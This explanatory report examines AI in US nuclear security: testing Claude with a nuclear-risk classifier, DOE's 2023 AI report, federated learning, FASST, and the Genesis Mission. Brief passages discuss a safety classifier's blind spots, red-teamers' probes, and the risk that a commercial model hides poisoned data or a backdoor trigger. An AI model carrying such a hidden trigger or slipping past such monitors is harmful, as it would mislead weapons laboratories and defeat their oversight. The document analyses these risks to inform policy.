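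These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. Proliferation detection has the same problem. If the test had included 100 harmless prompts, no false alarms would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, or as many as 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

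After Anthropic deployed it on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the classifier misses in real use.

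Anthropic's announcement also doesn't reveal how much help NNSA's testers could get from Claude in the first place. There may be good security reasons for the secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether the tests found a serious danger.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises the views of nuclear and AI experts at workshops that the Forum, an industry body for AI companies, held with a Vienna research centre in 2025. The experts did not test any models. They thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. It might help attackers piece together public information about a nuclear site, plan a way past its defences or deceive its staff. But an attacker's main obstacle is getting hold of nuclear material, and knowledge alone isn't enough to do that. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening security at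 nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the models' capabilities.

That conclusion suits AI companies, but it is also reasonable when applied to terrorists who would have to steal nuclear material. It is less reassuring about states, because a state that can produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium has already overcome the main obstacle and might well benefit from AI's help with engineering. The workshops deliberately set aside weapons development because assessing it would require highly classified information. Only tests that have access to such information, as NNSA's do, can properly assess the risk from states.

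In 2026 leading American AI companies agreed to let a government task force test their models before release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported in July that a bipartisan bill would direct NNSA to set up an AI nuclear evaluation programme. If passed, the bill would require NNSA to run the programme, whatever a later president or an AI company preferred.

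## Who should build secure AI for nuclear work, and how the argument reached FASST

NNSA can test a company's model for dangerous knowledge without exposing the model to any secrets. Using AI in weapons work is harder, because the most useful models would have to be trained on classified data. Carter and colleagues want DOE to prepare that data, own the computers and train large models itself. Their argument is spread across several chapters.

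### Classified data and who may prepare it

According to Chapter 10, before a model can learn from a weapons archive, a laboratory expert must guide four tasks for each dataset: choosing what the model will learn to predict, splitting the data into units it can process, writing down the physical laws that link the measurements, and labelling examples for particular jobs. Carter and colleagues write that this work "cannot be delegated to any other organization".

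Chapter 10 is probably right that the government should prepare the data, since someone who has never worked on a warhead would struggle to tell a faulty sensor from a surprising result. But the rule covers only data preparation. A company could still supply a general model for laboratory staff to train further on classified data, so the chapter's case for government-built models is much weaker.

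DOE was also badly prepared for the work it couldn't hand over. Carter and colleagues admit in Chapters 14 and 19 that its data infrastructure lags behind industry's. Classified, commercial and open data carry different restrictions, and each facility stores them in its own way. Many records don't show whether a dataset came from an experiment or a simulation. Some facilities lack long-term storage and have to discard data.

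Chapter 14 sets a timetable for fixing this. DOE would agree on policies for standards and security in the first three years, but would combine data across classification levels only in years five to ten, or 2028 to 2033 counting from the report's publication. The model that drafts weapon designs would probably have to wait for at least some of this work, since it depends on records from many sites.

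A commercial cloud would let a laboratory rent extra computers when needed, but in Chapter 18 Carter and colleagues warn that it makes data harder to move and keep secure. They suggest, as an alternative, a DOE-wide cloud that would provide computing time wherever the data already are. They still expect everyday AI at the laboratories to run on commercial software, with extra work where it falls short of DOE's security needs.

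### Training on data that stay where they are

Their main technical answer to scattered, sensitive data is federated learning, a way to train one model at several sites without collecting the data in one place. It works in rounds:

1. A central computer sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own data and works out how the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) should change.
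3. The sites send back these changes and keep the data.
4. The central computer combines the changes, updates the model and starts the next round.

In the commonest version, a site with more data has more influence:

change to the shared model = sum of (site's share of the data × site's proposed change)

As an invented example, suppose Los Alamos holds 60% of the records, Livermore 30% and Sandia 10%, and they propose changing one parameter by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 respectively. Weighting these by each lab's share of the records changes the shared parameter by 0.12 − 0.03 + 0.05, or +0.14.

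The proposed changes can themselves reveal information about a site's data. One remedy is for pairs of sites to disguise their changes with random numbers. If Los Alamos adds a secret number to its change and Livermore subtracts the same number from its own, the two cancel in the total, and the central computer never receives either site's true change.

This hides what each site sends, but not what the finished model has learned. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, using only queries to the model, recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some contained people's names and phone numbers. Someone might recover parts of warhead designs in the same way from a model trained on them, wherever the designs were stored during training.

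Developers can reduce the risk by adding random noise during training, so that no single record affects the model much. This suits hospital records better than weapons data, because a hospital wants to publish the general pattern while protecting each patient, and in weapons work the general pattern may be the secret. If a thousand documents reflect the same design principle, hiding any one of them doesn't hide the principle. Noise would also obscure the rare real tests, which are NNSA's most valuable data.

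Chapter 17 presents federated learning as a way to speed up model development, but Chapter 19 lists trustworthy, confidential federated learning among requirements "for which no solutions are currently known". Chapter 19's description fits classified work better. The safe course is to treat a trained model as secretly as the most secret data it learned from, which rules out sharing it with most open-science researchers. Even among people with clearances, a model could reveal facts to someone with no need to know them.

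Federated learning could still be useful among the three weapons laboratories. If all the sites and users have the same clearance and need to know, it avoids moving huge datasets and building one archive that a single spy could steal.

### The claim that DOE had the computers

Carter and colleagues thought DOE already had more than enough computing power to compete. They wrote that by late 2023, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne would have nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system, which had taken months to train GPT-4.

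They don't show the calculation, but their other figures allow a rough check. Frontier had reached 1.1 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), and they expected Aurora to provide twice as much. The total would be 3.3 exaflops, which implies about 0.66 for OpenAI. But Aurora was late. In the November 2023 world ranking it reached only 0.585 exaflops, with about half the machine running. The two computers then had about 1.7 exaflops together, which reduces the claimed lead to about two and a half times.

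The ranking's unit is a bigger problem because it measures high-precision arithmetic, which physics simulations need. Companies train language models with faster, less precise arithmetic on machines designed for it, so a lead in one kind of computing may not carry over to the other. Chapter 18 acknowledges that at larger scales DOE's supercomputers are "materially different" from the systems behind industry's recent advances, but describes them as well suited to much of the initial, small-scale AI work.

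DOE also has to share its machines among many projects. If OpenAI's system needed 90 days to train a model, a computer five times as powerful could do it in 18 days if it did nothing else, but would need 180 days if the project got a tenth of its time. Carter and colleagues warned that the new AI methods could overwhelm DOE's computers and asked for at least several more exascale machines.

Industry soon moved far ahead in machines for training AI. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors, while Frontier has about 37,600 older ones from AMD. By November 2026 DOE was relying partly on companies for computing capacity. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists the Genesis Mission's first-year achievements, including Lux, a new AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners.

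DOE kept its lead in simulation. Livermore's El Capitan, which NNSA uses for classified weapons work, was ranked the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. A surrogate model for one physics module is far smaller than a leading language model, so NNSA could train many of the models it wanted on computers like El Capitan. The claim of a fivefold lead was misleading mainly because it suggested that DOE could also match industry at building the largest general models.

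### From the workshops to FASST

In October 2023 Jason Pruet of Los Alamos, a member of the report's programme committee, gave two briefings on it. The longer slide deck, *AI for Science, Energy and Security* by Stevens, Carter and colleagues, calls the report a blueprint for a "comprehensive DOE-wide effort". Its last slide is titled "Frontiers of AI for Science, Security and Technology". Seven months later DOE announced the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative.

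The shorter set, by Stevens, Carter and colleagues under the same title, doesn't use that name but includes much of what FASST later proposed. It proposes a national effort "in the tradition of nuclear and high energy physics", with a joint research plan and AI computers that build on DOE's exascale machines. It omits stockpile modernisation, which the longer set lists as a use of AI for inverse design (working back from desired properties to a design that has them).

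Rick Stevens of Argonne, another committee member, presented the slides *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* in September 2024. They begin with the workshops, then cover President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, NNSA's AI strategy and finally FASST. One slide describes the order's instructions to DOE as consistent with the 2023 report's priorities. The order directed DOE to work with industry and universities on foundation models for science, energy and national security.

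The link between the report and FASST's name is well documented, because its authors were using almost the same words before DOE announced the initiative. They also clearly saw FASST as a continuation of their work. Only timing and resemblance suggest that the report persuaded DOE's leaders to propose FASST or shaped the executive order. There was also other pressure to act, since ChatGPT had made AI a political priority and a DOE advisory committee had already recommended a major programme of AI for science in 2020.

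FASST had four parts: data ready for AI training, very large AI computers, safe and trustworthy models, and applications. These correspond closely to the 2023 report's main recommendations. In a September 2024 request for information, DOE asked companies, universities and others how it should build each part and partner with them. The request suggests that DOE had not yet decided how much to build itself.

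The money had to come from Congress. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. That July, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorised FASST. Stevens gives its cost as $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year. That is roughly nine times the annual cost of the Exascale Computing Project, which the laboratories used as their model and which cost $1.8 billion over seven years, not counting the computers.

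Congress didn't pass the bill, and it expired in January 2025. Passing it would not have guaranteed the money, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must provide the funds separately.

### Bringing commercial models to the data

Commercial models kept improving while FASST awaited funding, which strengthened the case for using them instead of building new ones. Stevens and colleagues, who wrote the 2023 report, thought that sufficiently powerful foundation models might drive many of the uses it describes, directly or indirectly. If so, a laboratory that can run such a model on its own secure systems has less reason to spend years building another.

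NNSA's laboratories began doing this in 2025. In January OpenAI and Los Alamos announced an agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network. In July Anthropic announced that it would make Claude available to about 10,000 staff at Livermore.

NNSA then also tried a commercial cloud. FedScoop found in federal spending records that NNSA's weapons office gave Amazon's cloud business, AWS, $10 million for a pilot called the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator". The pilot will test basic AI concepts in a secure, classified cloud, and is part of a $30 million contract that should run until 2027. NNSA evidently thinks it can manage the security problems that Chapter 18 associates with commercial clouds, at least for a trial.

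Running a model on an isolated government network addresses the most obvious worry, that questions and documents will reach the company, but other worries remain. The laboratory can't inspect everything the company used for training, so it can't rule out that someone planted misleading data or a hidden trigger. Carter and colleagues wanted a detailed record of the data and algorithms behind every master model, so that researchers could repeat and check its results. Companies seldom provide anything like this for their leading models.

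After a laboratory adapts a commercial model to classified documents, the model may contain them in compressed form, and anyone who steals it might get much of the archive in one file. A model the laboratory had built itself would pose the same problem. The risk is therefore a reason to protect trained models carefully, but it doesn't favor either kind of developer.

Buying commercial AI also makes a laboratory dependent on its supplier. The company can change its prices or stop supporting an old version, while a warhead may stay in service for decades. A laboratory that has validated one version for a sensitive task must validate the next before switching to it. Keeping a permanent copy of the model would help, but the laboratory would then give up the rapid improvement that made the commercial product attractive.

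Commercial models are probably the better choice for searching documents, writing code and helping new staff, because companies spend far more on them than DOE could and staff can check the output. The case for building in-house is strongest for surrogate models of weapons physics, where the laboratories have the data and the experts, and no company has much reason to compete. This leaves DOE with rather little need for the most expensive part of the 2023 vision, which was training a general model to rival the best commercial ones.

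### What the Genesis Mission took up

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put DOE in charge. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Like FASST, it combines computing, scientific data and AI models in one programme for the whole department, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove that its designers worked from the 2023 report. It could start without a new law, unlike FASST.

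Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). Most have a close relative in the 2023 report:

| Genesis challenge | Closest proposal in the 2023 report |
|---|---|
| Detect and respond to nuclear or radiological attacks | AI that finds radioactive sources in cities and ports |
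| Trace recovered radioactive material to its source | None among the NNSA grand challenges |
| Find signs of nuclear proliferation | A worldwide detection system |
| Search old weapons tests and nuclear research | A model trained on the whole weapons record |
| Schedule and steer weapons experiments | Surrogates that help choose the next experiment |
| Speed up safety planning at hazardous sites | None among the NNSA grand challenges |
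| Link weapon designers and factories more closely | Designs optimised for ease of manufacture |

One challenge is that some of the old unclassified research still exists only as handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film, which someone has to digitise before any model can learn from it.

Outside experts who spoke to Scientific American were fairly calm about the nuclear work. Herbert Lin of Stanford called AI "just another way of doing computers" and said nobody was proposing to let it launch weapons. He worried that people would treat AI as an oracle, particularly when judging whether an attack had happened. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, thought DOE was the natural home for the programme because it has the laboratories and computers. But he warned that faster science could produce dangerous results, such as a route to biological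 weapons, and wanted some of the money to go to countermeasures and cybersecurity.

A week after the order, NNSA asked industry, universities and think tanks for ideas, with replies due by 23 January 2026. According to *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (NNSA, 2025), the request covered classified AI, model development, forms of partnership, and the curation of training data. Chapter 10 had said that no other organisation could do the data curation. The two positions are compatible if companies supply the tools and laboratory experts make the decisions, but NNSA was looking for more outside help than the 2023 report had envisaged.

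NNSA also wants to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" with these partners. In its announcement, NNSA doesn't explain how much the models would change themselves or who would approve the changes. This is a serious gap for weapons work, because a model that keeps changing needs repeated validation.

ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that by July 2026 NNSA planned to combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges for its own missions. The projects made public that month were mostly civilian, even at the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

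The Genesis programme grew quickly. A $293 million funding call in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and in October DOE announced another $159 million in awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By its first anniversary, Genesis had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and its list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33.

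These numbers measure activity, and most of the projects were too new to have produced much. The Department of Energy (DOE) doesn't report nuclear security separately in its totals, so it's hard to tell from them how much secure AI NNSA has gained. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If those reports are right, Genesis may be taking money from the experiments and basic science that produce the training data its models need.
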